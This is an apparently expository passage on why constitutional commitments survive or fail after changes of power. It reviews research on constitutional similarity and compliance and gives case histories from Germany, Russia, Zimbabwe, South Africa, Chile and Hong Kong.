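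Japan is the best-known case. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation, gave members of his staff a week to draft a constitution. Most of the Japanese elite had wanted to keep the Meiji constitution of 1889, and some hoped to replace or heavily amend the American draft once the occupiers left. Yet the draft matched the Meiji constitution on 81 percent of topics and the US Constitution on only 73 percent.

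Elkins calls this a startling sign of domestic influence on an imposed document. It is less startling given that, of the 62 constitutions then in force for which he had data, seven foreign ones were more similar to the new constitution than the Meiji constitution was. The constitutional norms of 1946 may therefore have shaped the list of topics at least as much as Japan's own past did.

The score also doesn't reflect the most important changes. Both constitutions cover the emperor, which counts as a match, but the Meiji constitution made him sovereign and its successor made him a symbol of the state without governing powers. Article 9, in which Japan renounces war, met a central American demand, yet adding or removing one of the 112 topics changes the score by less than 0.01.

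Elkins suspects that targeted changes to a constitution suit an occupier better than wholesale transplants, which rarely survive. Haiti's 1918 constitution, written during an American occupation, made it easier for foreigners to hold land, which American investors wanted for agriculture. An occupier could therefore get what it wanted from a constitution that looked almost entirely domestic.

Constitutions written under foreign occupation tend to be short-lived, so familiar content doesn't seem to be enough to make them last. In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton offer an explanation based on Weingast's coordination theory. Citizens may not know the limits set by a constitution that foreigners and a few local leaders drafted behind closed doors, and may not regard those limits as their own. They also have little reason to organise against violations while a foreign army enforces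 the limits for them. Cuba's 1902 constitution let the United States intervene if democratic institutions failed, and rival Cuban factions tried to draw the Americans in on their own side instead of compromising.

By 2008, Japan's postwar constitution had gone 62 years without a formal amendment. Elkins suggests that American military protection may have preserved it, or that its drafters may have happened to find a stable balance between domestic interests. Neither explanation depends on how much of the Meiji constitution the new one retained.

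### Democracies that kept an authoritarian constitution

New rulers sometimes keep the old constitution. The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that seven in ten countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under a constitution written by an authoritarian regime. Some soon replaced it and others did not, a difference Albertus and Menaldo attribute to how firmly the outgoing elite controlled the transition.

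*A Constitution I Am Used To?* (Couto, Lopes and Albala, 2025) examines what keeps constitutions in place in 17 Latin American democracies. By its coding, nine of these countries inherited a constitution from authoritarian rule. Mexico, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Chile kept theirs, while Colombia, Ecuador and Bolivia replaced them. Of the eight countries whose constitutions had democratic origins, only Venezuela adopted a new one under democracy. Six of the nine and seven of the eight therefore kept their constitutions, a difference too small to show that authoritarian origins matter either way.

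The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each condition is present or absent in a country and looks for combinations that always accompany the outcome. Two combinations covered most of the countries that kept their constitutions. Both included a large number of constitutional rights, together with either a short history of replacement, as in Mexico and Guatemala, or easy legal change, as in Peru. Chile needed a separate explanation, and its voters have since rejected two replacement drafts.

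The prominence of rights suggests, on thin evidence, that a constitution offering something to many groups gives each of them a reason to leave it alone. Twelve of the 13 constitutions that survived had more than 48 rights, but so did two of the four that did not. The six conditions allow 64 combinations, and the 17 countries fall into 15 of them. When nearly every country has a different combination, some formula will almost always fit the outcomes. Couto and colleagues also chose the cut-off for protest with Chile in mind, although moving it made little difference. A constitution that survives has more time to gain rights by amendment, so a long list of rights may partly be a result of survival.

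### Copying, bargaining and fashion

The simplest explanation for continuity is that drafters, who are often in a hurry, copy what is at hand. Officials know the old procedures, and nobody gains much by changing, for example, how a parliamentary session opens. Drafters elsewhere have copied whole clauses from foreign texts, including the typographical errors. Copying would explain why occupation makes so little difference to the overall score. Constitutions written under occupation resemble their predecessors as closely as those written by elites managing their own reform, even though an elite that has just lost a war presumably has less bargaining power.

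A second explanation is that outgoing elites bargain to keep the provisions that protect them. If so, those provisions especially should survive a negotiated transition but disappear when the elites are defeated outright. Albertus and Menaldo's work on elite control supports the first prediction. Alabama fits both reasonably well, since protection for slavery grew stronger while slaveholders wrote the constitution and ended after their defeat. Similarity scores are a poor test of this explanation because the provisions an elite cares about may be only a few out of a hundred.

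Both explanations can be right about different parts of the same document. Copying probably accounts for most of the text, and bargaining for some of the clauses that people would fight over. A commitment may therefore last through inertia if powerful people lose nothing by it, but it has to survive a negotiation if it restrains them.

Global trends in constitution-writing complicate both, since they make unrelated constitutions alike. According to Elkins and colleagues, nearly every constitutional right has become steadily more common over time, except the right to bear arms. Few politicians want to argue against a right in a constitutional assembly. Two constitutions whose drafters never consulted each other's text may therefore both guarantee a right to education because most constitutions of their generation do.

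Other researchers tracked the spread of individual legal provisions around the world and found two influences besides this global trend. Shared colonial history affects which provisions countries adopt, and countries tend to adopt basic provisions before more advanced ones. A former colony's new constitution may therefore resemble its old one because the drafters valued continuity, because both texts descend from the same imperial model, or because the country has reached the stage at which most countries adopt the provisions the texts share.

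Changing fashions in constitution-writing also distort the scores. An old constitution might contain ten rights from a list of 75. If one successor keeps all ten and adds thirty more, it matches the old constitution on 45 of the 75 items and scores 0.60. If another drops five of the ten and adds nothing, it scores 0.93. The second successor appears far more faithful, even though it abolished half the old rights and the first kept them all. Elkins and colleagues make this point in reply to the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg, who had taken falling similarity to the US Constitution as a sign of its declining influence. They give the example of a typewriter and a personal computer, which share few features on a modern checklist although the computer plainly descends from the typewriter.

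Old constitutions seem to have had a lasting influence on later ones. Ernst (2025), in *Ramdas et al. on the Diffusion of Constitutions*, reports that Tejas Ramdas, Tom Ginsburg and colleagues compared 16 famous constitutions with 572 written between 1900 and 2020. The influence of the oldest models fell until the Second World War and then, unexpectedly, levelled off after the 1950s. The US Constitution of 1789 and the French constitution of 1848 never lost their influence entirely, which the researchers attribute to institutional inertia. The French constitution lasted less than four years, so its text continued to influence constitutions abroad long after it had ceased to apply in France.

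### Why shared wording does not show that a commitment survived

A commitment binds someone for somebody else's benefit, and usually relies on a court or an organised group to defend it. A new constitution can copy the old clause while all of these change. The new rulers may appoint different judges, ban the union that used to defend the right, or add an emergency power elsewhere in the text. Comparing the new clause with the old one would not reveal any of these changes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a related limit, because two sets of drafters can use the same words with different intentions.

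Low similarity between the old and new constitutions does not prove that a commitment failed. New drafters may express an old protection in modern language, or courts may protect a right that the text no longer mentions.

The US Constitution is one of the more stable texts in *Sticky Legacies*, with 99 percent of its original sections still present in 1907. The Fifteenth Amendment, added in 1870, forbade the states to deny anyone the vote on account of race. Its wording was unchanged in 1901, when Alabama adopted a constitution whose literacy tests, property requirements and poll tax removed nearly all Black voters from the rolls.

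## Data on whether constitutional rights are obeyed

To detect a broken promise like the one to Alabama's Black voters, researchers have to record how governments act as well as which rights their constitutions guarantee. Lawyers call rights as written *de jure* and rights in practice *de facto*, and compliance research tries to measure the gap between them.

### How researchers score obedience

David Law and Mila Versteeg built the first large dataset on whether governments obey constitutional rights for *Sham Constitutions* (2013). They searched 729 constitutions adopted by 188 countries between 1946 and 2010 for fifteen rights, ranging from the ban on torture to the right to education. They then scored each country by the share of its promises that the government kept, using human rights ratings that mostly began in 1981. If a constitution contains ten of the rights, and the government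 fully respects six, half respects two and ignores two, the country scores 7 out of 10. Some measures of practice were crude. For example, they used literacy to measure respect for the right to education, so a government could look disobedient because its country was poor.

The newer Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database covers fourteen rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Its data on what constitutions say come from the texts that Elkins and colleagues collected. Its data on practice come from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which thousands of experts rate political institutions, usually on a five-point scale. A rule scores 1 if the constitution contains it and the experts place practice in one of the top two categories, 0 if the constitution contains it but they rate practice lower, and 0.5 if the constitution omits it, whatever the government does. An index combines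 the fourteen scores and has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1.

This scoring makes sense while a constitution stays the same. When the constitution changes, the score and the government's conduct can come apart.

| What happens | Score before | Score after | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government starts violating a right in the constitution | 1 | 0 | Worse |
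| A new constitution drops a right, and the government then starts violating it | 1 | 0.5 | Worse |
| A new constitution drops a right that the government still respects | 1 | 0.5 | Same |
| A new constitution drops a right that the government was already violating | 0 | 0.5 | Same |
| A new constitution adds a right that the government already respected | 0.5 | 1 | Same |

A dictator can therefore improve his score by repealing a right he violates. The same is true under Law and Versteeg's method, which counts violations only of rights that are still in the constitution.

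Varieties of Democracy instead asks experts whether the executive respects the constitution. Their answers correlate with the fourteen-rule index at about 0.7, but China scores higher than the United States in 2020. The experts may have had different rules in mind for different countries, which is a good reason to prefer a measure tied to specific promises.

Compliance on the fourteen-rule index rose over the twentieth century, mostly around 1990. It correlates strongly with democracy (0.72) and only weakly with income per person (0.26). Some of the correlation with democracy is built in, because the fourteen rules include free speech, free assembly and the right to form parties.

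### Rights with an organisation behind them

Some rights seem to fare better than others once they are in a constitution. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, examined six political rights using data on 186 countries. They found that constitutional protection was associated with greater respect for organisational rights, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, but found no such link for rights that people hold as individuals.

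Chilton and Versteeg's later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, extended the comparison. Their summary of it, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, lists freedom of religion, along with the rights to form unions and political parties, among the rights associated with better outcomes. Free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and healthcare show no such association.

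The proposed explanation is that organisational rights help to build organisations that can defend them. Guaranteeing the right to unionise, for example, makes it easier for unions to form, recruit members and collect dues. If a government later attacks the right, the unions have officials whose jobs depend on it, money for lawyers, and members who can strike. A prisoner tortured by the police usually has no comparable support. The line between organisational and individual rights is not sharp, though, since newspapers are organisations with a stake in free speech, and people can practise a religion alone.

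The result fits the theoretical prediction that rights do better when their holders already belong to a union, church or party. But the causation could also run the other way, with strong unions getting their right into the constitution and then defending themselves as they would have done anyway. The review essay *Empirical constitutional studies* describes the book's results as credible but lists isolating causal effects among the persistent difficulties of this research. The direction may not matter much for predicting which rights will last, since a right with a strong organisation behind it looks safer either way. It matters a good deal to a drafter who hopes that writing down a right will lead people to form such an organisation.

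Linos, in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, welcomes the theory as a possible source of resistance to populist leaders and authoritarian states. That seems reasonable when an elected government still has to deal with unions and churches. After a coup or revolution, though, the new rulers may dissolve these organisations first because they can resist. Averages across many countries can't show whether organisational rights keep their advantage after such a rupture, since most of the data come from years without one.

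### Whether new constitutions improve compliance

*Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, by Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, is the largest study of what happens when constitutions change, and it found that compliance rose after new constitutions. It used the compliance database for 175 countries since 1900 and tracked compliance from five years before each constitutional change to five years after it, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Compliance rose in all four groups of rules examined: property and the rule of law, basic rights, civil rights and political rights. Amendments had little effect, and it did not last.

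On average, new constitutions contained more than one additional rule out of the fourteen, which counts against the cynical explanation that rulers rewrite constitutions to remove limits they dislike. The last row of the table above suggests another explanation, because adding rights that a government already respects raises the index without any change in its behaviour.

The effect is also modest. In the year after a new constitution, the index rises by 0.066, or about a fifteenth of a standard deviation, once the researchers control for coups and changes in democracy. Their estimates for the year of adoption and the two years before it add up to a fall of 0.060. None of those three estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, but part of the later gain may be recovery from whatever crisis produced the new constitution.

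The estimated effect of becoming a democracy is about three times as large, at 0.202. When Gutmann and colleagues split the countries by regime, those that were autocracies after the change showed no significant improvement. Established democracies kept improving at roughly their earlier pace. Only countries that became democratic around the time of the new constitution clearly departed from their previous trend.

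This suggests that the political change is the main cause. Gutmann and colleagues argue that the constitution has an independent effect, because the 0.066 remains when they control for democracy. They may be right, but a single indicator of democracy can't capture everything that happens in a transition. If a new government also releases prisoners and reopens newspapers, some of the improvement may be wrongly credited to the constitution.

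The same pattern seems to hold after revolutions. Gutmann and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Jamie Bologna Pavlik, Justin Callais and Andrew Young, who compared fifteen revolutionary constitutions from 1976 to 2010 with ordinary ones and found that compliance increased significantly after the revolutionary ones. The sample is small. Democracy is also more likely to follow a revolutionary constitution, so the text itself may again explain little of the increase.

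A more basic problem with using any of these results to judge durability is that the index compares a government's conduct with the constitution in force at the time. If a revolution abolishes landowners' property rights and the new government keeps a different set of promises, compliance can look excellent even though the landowners lost everything they had been promised. High compliance after radical political change is therefore not direct evidence of whether the old commitments survived.

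Some features of a constitution seem to improve compliance while it is in force. Compliance is higher where the constitution allows the dismissal of a head of state or government who violates it, but requiring an oath to uphold it makes no detectable difference. Schnelle (2026) finds that including rival parties in the drafting promotes compliance and that mass participation by citizens is no substitute. Both findings fit the idea that constitutions are obeyed when someone with power has a reason to defend them.

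### Long lists of rights

In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that long lists of constitutional rights can make people less safe. The median constitution contained 24 of the 102 rights on their list in 1946 and 44 in 2018. They compared 96 new constitutions adopted between 1951 and 2008, 23 with at least 55 rights and 73 with fewer.

They measured practice with the Human Rights Score, which combines several datasets on how governments treat people. After adoption, the countries with the longest lists scored 0.301 lower relative to those with shorter lists, a little under a third of a standard deviation. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths in the five years before adoption. The estimate stayed negative when the researchers set the dividing line between the groups anywhere from the 50th to the 90th percentile, but it was statistically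 significant only above roughly the 65th.

Their explanation is that a long list of rights gives governments excuses. A government can restrict speech to protect religion or human dignity, as Russia's has done, and claim to be obeying the constitution. Citizens then find it harder to agree that a violation has occurred, and so to coordinate in ways that might deter it. A government also can't afford to fulfil every social goal at once, so people may come to read the whole list, including the ban on torture, as aspirations.

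Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that they can't establish causation. Drafters who expect trouble might write longer lists of rights, and similar trends before adoption would not rule that out. Their result doesn't contradict the event study by Gutmann and colleagues, which compared countries with and without new constitutions, because Chilton and Versteeg compared longer new constitutions with shorter ones. But it complicates the earlier evidence from Latin America, where constitutions with many rights were more likely to survive. If both findings are right, a long list of rights may help a constitution last while making each right easier to ignore.

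Most of the public sees no such trade-off. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed Chileans shortly before Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum, and 77 percent of respondents thought more constitutional rights were better.

The sample also leaves out much of the turmoil that matters for durability. Chilton and Versteeg required data for the five years before each new constitution and the ten years after it, with no other new constitution in that period. This requirement excludes countries that went through several constitutions in quick succession, along with most constitutions written at independence.

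### After a coup

Successful coups reduce compliance more than any other crisis researchers have tested with the database. In data for 1951 to 2020, a successful coup lowered the yearly change in compliance by more than half the standard deviation of such changes. Full-scale civil conflict would have to last over ten years to do as much harm. Failed coups, banking crises and natural disasters had no detectable effect.

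The event study of new constitutions estimates a smaller fall of 0.053 after a successful coup, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But this estimate holds changes in democracy constant, and much of the harm from coups comes from ending democracy. Adding the model's estimate for losing democracy brings the fall to about 0.25. The same model estimates a drop of 0.209 when a country reinstates a former constitution. This is weak evidence, because Gutmann and colleagues included reinstatement only as a control and the estimate may rest on few cases, but it does not support the idea that restoring an old constitution restores obedience to it.

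Coup leaders often leave the constitution alone at first. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Coups and Constitutional Change*, found that only 42 percent of successful plotters start writing a new one within three years. In the published version, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) add that military plotters tend to use elected constitutional assemblies, but that most constitutions written after coups resemble those of other autocracies. The courts that should enforce these constitutions also tend to get worse. *Coups, regime transitions and institutional consequences*, a study of judicial quality and political corruption, links successful coups, especially military ones, to a decline in institutions.

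Compliance can also fall without a rupture. It dropped considerably in Poland and Hungary during the 2010s under elected governments, which is closer to a power shift than to a coup. Researchers have found that populist governments generally comply less with their constitutions.

National scores can show that obedience generally declines after such events, but they are a poor guide to what happens to a particular group. Suppose a new regime arrests the leaders of one union and leaves the others alone. Experts might still put freedom of association in the second-highest category, and the database would record full compliance. A better test would compare countries that went through the same kind of upheaval to see whether a right was better respected where the constitution had promised it.

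Bjørnskov, Freytag and Gutmann (2022) found, in *Coups and the dynamics of media freedom*, that constitutional protection of the media made no difference to whether media freedom declined after a coup. Declines were unlikely when the coup failed, when it overthrew an autocracy (presumably because there was less freedom to lose), or when the government it targeted was very small. The study covers only one right and one kind of rupture. Under Chilton and Versteeg's theory, constitutional protection should matter more for the rights of unions or churches.

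## Case histories of entrenched rights after a change of power

Zimbabwe's first constitution gave the right to life and the ownership of farmland the same special protection against amendment. During the 1980s the government mostly respected white farmers' land titles, while one of its army brigades killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland. An average compliance score would hide this difference. Explaining it requires knowing who could still insist on each right after the change of power, and how.

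### Germany: rights removed by legal means

Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution guaranteed rights including personal liberty, free speech and property, but it also contained two lawful ways of removing them. Article 48 let the president suspend seven of these rights in an emergency. Article 76 let a two-thirds majority in parliament change any part of the constitution.

Hitler used both within eight weeks of becoming chancellor. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven rights, and the police began arresting Communists. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let the cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. Stormtroopers stood in and around the chamber during the vote. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, and only the Social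 Democrats voted against.

A two-thirds rule protects a minority only if the minority can resist pressure. Hitler's Enabling Act passed in March 1933 with 444 votes, which would have been enough even if all 647 deputies had been present and 432 votes had been needed. The 444 included the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, which had more than 70 deputies and gave in to a mixture of threats and assurances. The party dissolved itself that July.

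The Enabling Act was limited to four years and left the upper house and the president's powers in place. But the government abolished the upper house in 1934, Hitler took over the presidency when Hindenburg died, and a parliament of Nazis renewed the Act. Nobody formally repealed the Weimar constitution. The legal form probably helped Hitler, because judges and civil servants could tell themselves they were still serving a lawful government.

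West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was meant to stop a parliament from voting itself out of existence again. Article 79 requires every amendment to change the constitution's text explicitly, which ended the Weimar practice of passing laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its wording. The article's eternity clause also forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the division of the country into states that take part in legislation. The Constitutional Court could declare a vote that broke these rules void, which would make the violation clear to the public.

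Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which bars amendments that affect certain core principles, protects less than its wording suggests. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones in secret and replaced review by judges with review by a body that parliament appointed. Three of the eight judges dissented. The court has since used the clause to limit European integration, which the drafters did not have in mind. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a constitution they freely adopt, and lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would limit what the new constitution could say.

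An eternity clause probably would not have saved the Weimar rights. The February 1933 decree suspended them under an emergency power, so Hitler could start the arrests without amending the constitution. The clause would have made the Enabling Act void, but someone would still have had to act on that, and few judges in 1933 showed any wish to. Germany has had an eternity clause since 1949, but it has been prosperous and has had no coup or revolution in that time, so the clause's long record is little evidence of what it would do in one.

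### Russia: rights that stayed in the text

Russia has never amended the rights chapter of its 1993 constitution, which protects free speech, forbids censorship and guarantees peaceful assembly. Only a specially convened constitutional assembly, not parliament, can amend the chapter, and none has ever met. Yet since March 2022 Russian courts have imprisoned people for contradicting the official account of the war in Ukraine.

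Boris Yeltsin handed the presidency to Vladimir Putin at the end of 1999 under the rules of Russia's constitution. Over the next few years, the state or its allies took control of the main independent television network, prosecutors jailed the country's richest businessman, and Putin ended the direct election of regional governors. The network, the businessman and the governors had all been able to resist the president in the 1990s. The Constitutional Court remained, but it upheld much of the legislation that strengthened Putin. Constitutional amendments in 2020 gave the president a way to have the court's judges removed and allowed Putin to run for two more terms. The European Court of Human Rights could still rule against Russia until 2022, when Russia left its jurisdiction.

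The way Russia got this constitution may be part of the explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia kept its Soviet-era constitution, which gave the legislature almost unlimited formal power. The legislature used this power to block Yeltsin's reforms. In September 1993, Yeltsin dissolved the legislature by decree. The Constitutional Court ruled the decree unlawful, and in October the army shelled the parliament building. The constitution that voters approved in December gave Yeltsin a very strong presidency. He had already won the conflict, so he had little need for the protection that a strong court or a divided government gives to politicians who may lose.

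In Spain, Poland and South Africa, rival groups negotiated the transition, and their constitutions have more checks on the executive than Russia's. Negotiation does not guarantee that such checks will last. Hungary negotiated its transition in round-table talks in 1989 and created one of the strongest constitutional courts in Europe, but an elected government weakened the court after 2010. Russia also had a long history of personal rule and, in the 2000s, a boom in oil revenue that the president controlled. One country's history is not enough to show how much each factor contributed to the outcome there.

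Many scholars in the 1990s judged Russia's constitution mostly by its text, the part that survived, and took its long list of rights as evidence that the country had broken with its past.

### Zimbabwe: protection with an expiry date

Britain, the white-led government in Rhodesia and the guerrilla movements fighting it agreed on Zimbabwe's first constitution at Lancaster House in London in 1979. It reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters, who were a few percent of the population, and protected those seats for seven years. For ten years the state could force the sale only of under-used farmland. It had to pay promptly, and the owner could take the money abroad. Until those periods ended, only a unanimous vote of the lower house could change either provision, so a single white member could block a change.

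Robert Mugabe's party won the 1980 election and left both guarantees in place until they expired. It abolished the reserved seats in 1987, as soon as the seven years were up. In December 1990, eight months after the land guarantee expired, it amended the constitution to let the state take any farmland and to bar courts from ruling the compensation unfair. Until then the government had mostly bought farms from willing sellers. It had hoped to resettle 162,000 families but resettled roughly 50,000.

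The government had practical reasons to wait. White farmers grew much of the country's food and earned much of its foreign currency, Britain was helping to pay for land purchases, and apartheid South Africa was a dangerous neighbour. Civilians in Matabeleland had no such leverage, although their right to life was entrenched for the same ten years as the farmers' property rights. Most of them supported a rival party, and between 1983 and 1987 the army killed thousands under emergency powers that the government had inherited from white rule.

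Mass seizures began in 2000, not when the guarantee ended. Voters had rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farmland without paying for the land itself, and a new opposition party supported by many white farmers was threatening to win the next election. Mugabe's party responded by adding the defeated land provision to the existing constitution, and its supporters occupied farms. When the Supreme Court ruled against the programme, the government pressed the chief justice into early retirement. A 2005 amendment barred farmers from contesting seizures in court. A regional tribunal ruled for the farmers in 2008, and southern African governments suspended it two years later.

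The farmers had ten years of legal protection, and most of them stayed on the land for about twenty. The government could lawfully take the farms once the protection expired, but its fear of losing power better explains when it took them.

### South Africa: a more flexible property clause

South Africa's negotiators knew what Lancaster House had promised, and the property clause in their 1996 constitution has no expiry date. It is also less generous to owners. The state may expropriate land in the public interest, which expressly includes land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and market value is only one of the factors a court must weigh. To amend the clause, the government needs the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

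The clause was part of a larger bargain. According to Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the bargain also included five years of power-sharing with the party that had run apartheid, a veto for whites in some local decisions, and job protection for soldiers, police and civil servants. In their view, the outgoing government had close to a veto over the design of the new state. They also note that the old elite kept control of much of the economy and that land reform has been slow.

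It is less clear that the property clause slowed South Africa's land reform. A panel set up by parliament and chaired by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded in 2017 that corruption, lack of political will and the diversion of funds to well-connected people had been more serious obstacles than the duty to pay compensation. In 2021 the governing African National Congress tried to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation, but the amendment won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. A radical party that also wanted expropriation voted against the bill because it thought the bill didn't go far enough. The government then used the flexibility it already had under the existing clause. A statute the president signed in 2025 allows expropriation without compensation in certain cases, such as abandoned land, and leaves the constitution unchanged.

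South Africa's property clause gave owners weaker guarantees than Zimbabwe's but has protected them for three times as long. That fits the argument that people have less reason to discard a constitution if they can get part of what they want under it. But white South Africans also had more economic power than white Zimbabweans, and the African National Congress spent its first decades in office without a serious threat of losing power. Comparing two countries isn't enough to separate these explanations.

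### Chile: rules written by the departing side

Chile is one of many democracies that began under a dictatorship's constitution. Albertus and Menaldo count 80 such cases among 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006, and democratic governments later scrapped 26 of these constitutions. Their list omits South Africa, presumably because their definition of democracy requires a governing party to have lost power.

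The 80 inherited constitutions look less stable when amendments count as well. Democratic governments changed 50 of them, though some of the changes were minor. Another eight democracies collapsed without having changed theirs. Only 22 of the constitutions were still in force and unchanged in 2006.

Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why an elected government might keep such a constitution. Its opponents may not agree on what should replace it. A government that ignores the clauses it dislikes gives other groups reason to fear for the clauses they rely on. Weingast's coordination argument also applies, but here the constitution helps the old elite and the army act together, so an attempt to breach it could set off a coup.

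An inherited constitution seems to protect a former dictator. Within a year of leaving office, 17 percent of the last dictators before a democratic transition had been exiled, jailed or killed, and Albertus and Menaldo estimate that an inherited constitution made such punishment 25 percent less likely. However, a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution might have been strong enough to escape punishment without one. The figures also leave out punishment after the first year. South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan left office in 1988 and faced no punishment while his chosen successor was president. A court sentenced him to death in 1996, though he was soon spared execution.

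General Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution is the best-known example. The regime held a referendum on it under a state of emergency, with no organised opposition, and reported 67 percent in favour. The constitution strongly protected private property and let the armed forces and other institutions appoint more than a quarter of the senators. The military kept control of its own promotions and received a share of the country's copper revenue. After Pinochet lost a 1988 referendum on staying in power, the regime used the results to design an electoral system for the coming democracy.

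Each district elected two members, and a coalition won both seats only if it had more than twice the votes of the runner-up. If one coalition won 65 percent of the vote and the other 35, each got one seat. In most districts, between a third and a half of voters supported the right. In 2001 it won 39.1 percent of the vote and 47.5 percent of the seats in the lower house. Important constitutional changes required majorities of three-fifths or two-thirds, so the right had enough seats to block them.

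Chile's elected governments obeyed these rules and gradually negotiated their removal. In 2005 they abolished the appointed senators and reduced the military's political role, and in 2015 Congress replaced the electoral system. Albertus and Menaldo find that the death of the former dictator raises the rate at which democracies change an inherited constitution by 156 percent. They find no such effect from the deaths of caretaker leaders who had held office for less than a year, which suggests that the loss of a powerful patron matters more than the passage of time. Yet Chile's main reform came more than a year before Pinochet died. By the time of the reform, he had spent 16 months under arrest in Britain, and centre-left presidents were filling some of the appointed Senate seats, so the right had less to lose by giving up those seats.

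The personal protections eroded unevenly. Albertus and Menaldo list thirteen senior figures of the regime, and the harshest sentence among them was four years in prison, for corruption. Their list omits Manuel Contreras, the head of the secret police, who died in custody in 2015 with sentences totaling more than 500 years. In 1978 Pinochet decreed an amnesty for most political crimes since the coup. Nobody has repealed it, but from the late 1990s Chilean judges stopped applying it to many of the killings and disappearances, which exposed Pinochet's men to prosecution. In Russia, a similar gap between legal text and practice deprived citizens of their rights.

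In 2020, after mass protests, 78 percent of Chilean voters asked for a new constitution. A left-dominated convention wrote a draft, which 62 percent rejected in 2022. A right-dominated council wrote another, which 56 percent rejected in 2023. The 1980 constitution is therefore still in force, without most of the clauses that protected the people who wrote it. Congress also made it easier to amend in 2022. It has survived more because Chileans failed to agree on a replacement than because of any power the old regime still has.

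### Hong Kong: a promise to a foreign government

Pinochet's supporters stayed in Chile with an army and a bloc of senators, but the people of Hong Kong had to rely on a foreign government that was about to leave. In the 1984 Joint Declaration, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its economic system, its courts and its freedoms of speech, assembly and association for fifty years after the 1997 handover. Hong Kong's residents were not a party to the treaty, which names no court or arbitrator to settle disputes. China's legislature has the final authority to interpret the local constitution.

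The promise to Hong Kong held reasonably well at first. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, a pro-business party withdrew its support, and the local government dropped the bill. In 2020, after a year of much larger and sometimes violent protests, Beijing bypassed the local legislature and imposed a security law itself. Police arrested most of the leading opposition politicians, and the largest independent union federation voted to disband. A new electoral law reduced the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. The treaty's text did not change, although a spokesman for China's foreign ministry had already said in 2017 that the treaty no longer had practical significance.

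Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent of the size of the mainland's in 1997 but about 2 percent in 2020, so China had less to lose from damaging it. Growing strength does not fully explain China's actions, though, because it could have taken the territory by force in 1984. Its leaders also had a stronger motive to act because they saw the protests as a threat to their own rule. Britain declared China in breach and offered residents a route to citizenship, which well over 100,000 people have used to move, but it could not restore the rights in Hong Kong itself.

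According to Chilton and Versteeg's theory, unions and parties should have defended these rights, but they did not last either, because the authorities made it too dangerous to continue. The commercial promises have lasted much better. Hong Kong still has its own convertible currency, low taxes and common-law courts for business disputes, all useful to Beijing.

### Civil codes that outlived their regimes

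The law that governs contracts, property and inheritance between private persons often survives when constitutions do not. Napoleon's Civil Code of 1804 is still in force in France, after two emperors, several kings, the Vichy regime and four more republics. When the monarchy returned in 1814, its constitutional charter expressly kept the code. The code's definition of ownership has not changed since 1804. The German Civil Code took effect in 1900 under an emperor and remained in force under the Weimar Republic, the Nazis and the Federal Republic. Even communist East Germany kept it until 1976. Administrative law can be similarly durable. After Germany's revolution, the jurist Otto Mayer wrote that "constitutional law passes, administrative law remains".

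Rules on leases and loans tend to survive a change of power because they place few limits on a ruler and would take years to rewrite. The Nazis planned a "people's code" to replace the German civil code but never finished it. Civil codes are less likely to survive when new rulers object to private property itself. The Bolsheviks abolished most of the old private law and repudiated the tsar's debts, and the Chinese Communists abolished the Nationalists' codes in 1949.

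A legal code can remain in force without protecting the people who most need it. The opening section of the German Civil Code, under which every human being has legal capacity from birth, stayed in place while the Nazi government stripped Jewish Germans of their citizenship, their businesses and finally all their property, mostly through special decrees. Judges helped by reading Nazi doctrine into the code's general references to good faith and good morals. For most other Germans, a contract of sale worked in 1938 much as it had in 1928. East Germany later nationalised industry and broke up large estates, while the code's ownership rules still applied to the property that remained private.

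### How far these histories can be trusted

In most of these cases the defenders of a right lost their power before the right disappeared. German police were already arresting Communists when parliament voted on the Enabling Act, and Russia's television networks and governors had lost their independence long before the harshest speech laws. The rulers also took care to use legal procedures. Mugabe amended Zimbabwe's constitution to take the farms, and Putin amended Russia's to stay in office. They evidently valued the appearance of legality, but each could obtain it once the people who might have refused had lost their power.

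These are famous cases, though, and writers pick famous cases because they already know how they ended. Suppose that 80 of 100 entrenched rights have organised defenders, and that half of the rights with defenders survive, as do half of those without. Then 40 of the 50 survivors had defenders, and so did 40 of the 50 failures. Someone who looked only at the survivors could wrongly conclude that defenders save rights. Including failures guards against that mistake, but it still leaves out rights that lasted or lapsed without anyone noticing.

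Whether a guarantee counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In 1999 the Lancaster House land guarantee looked like a success that had lasted past its expiry date, and in 2010 many people would have called the promises to Hong Kong a success too.

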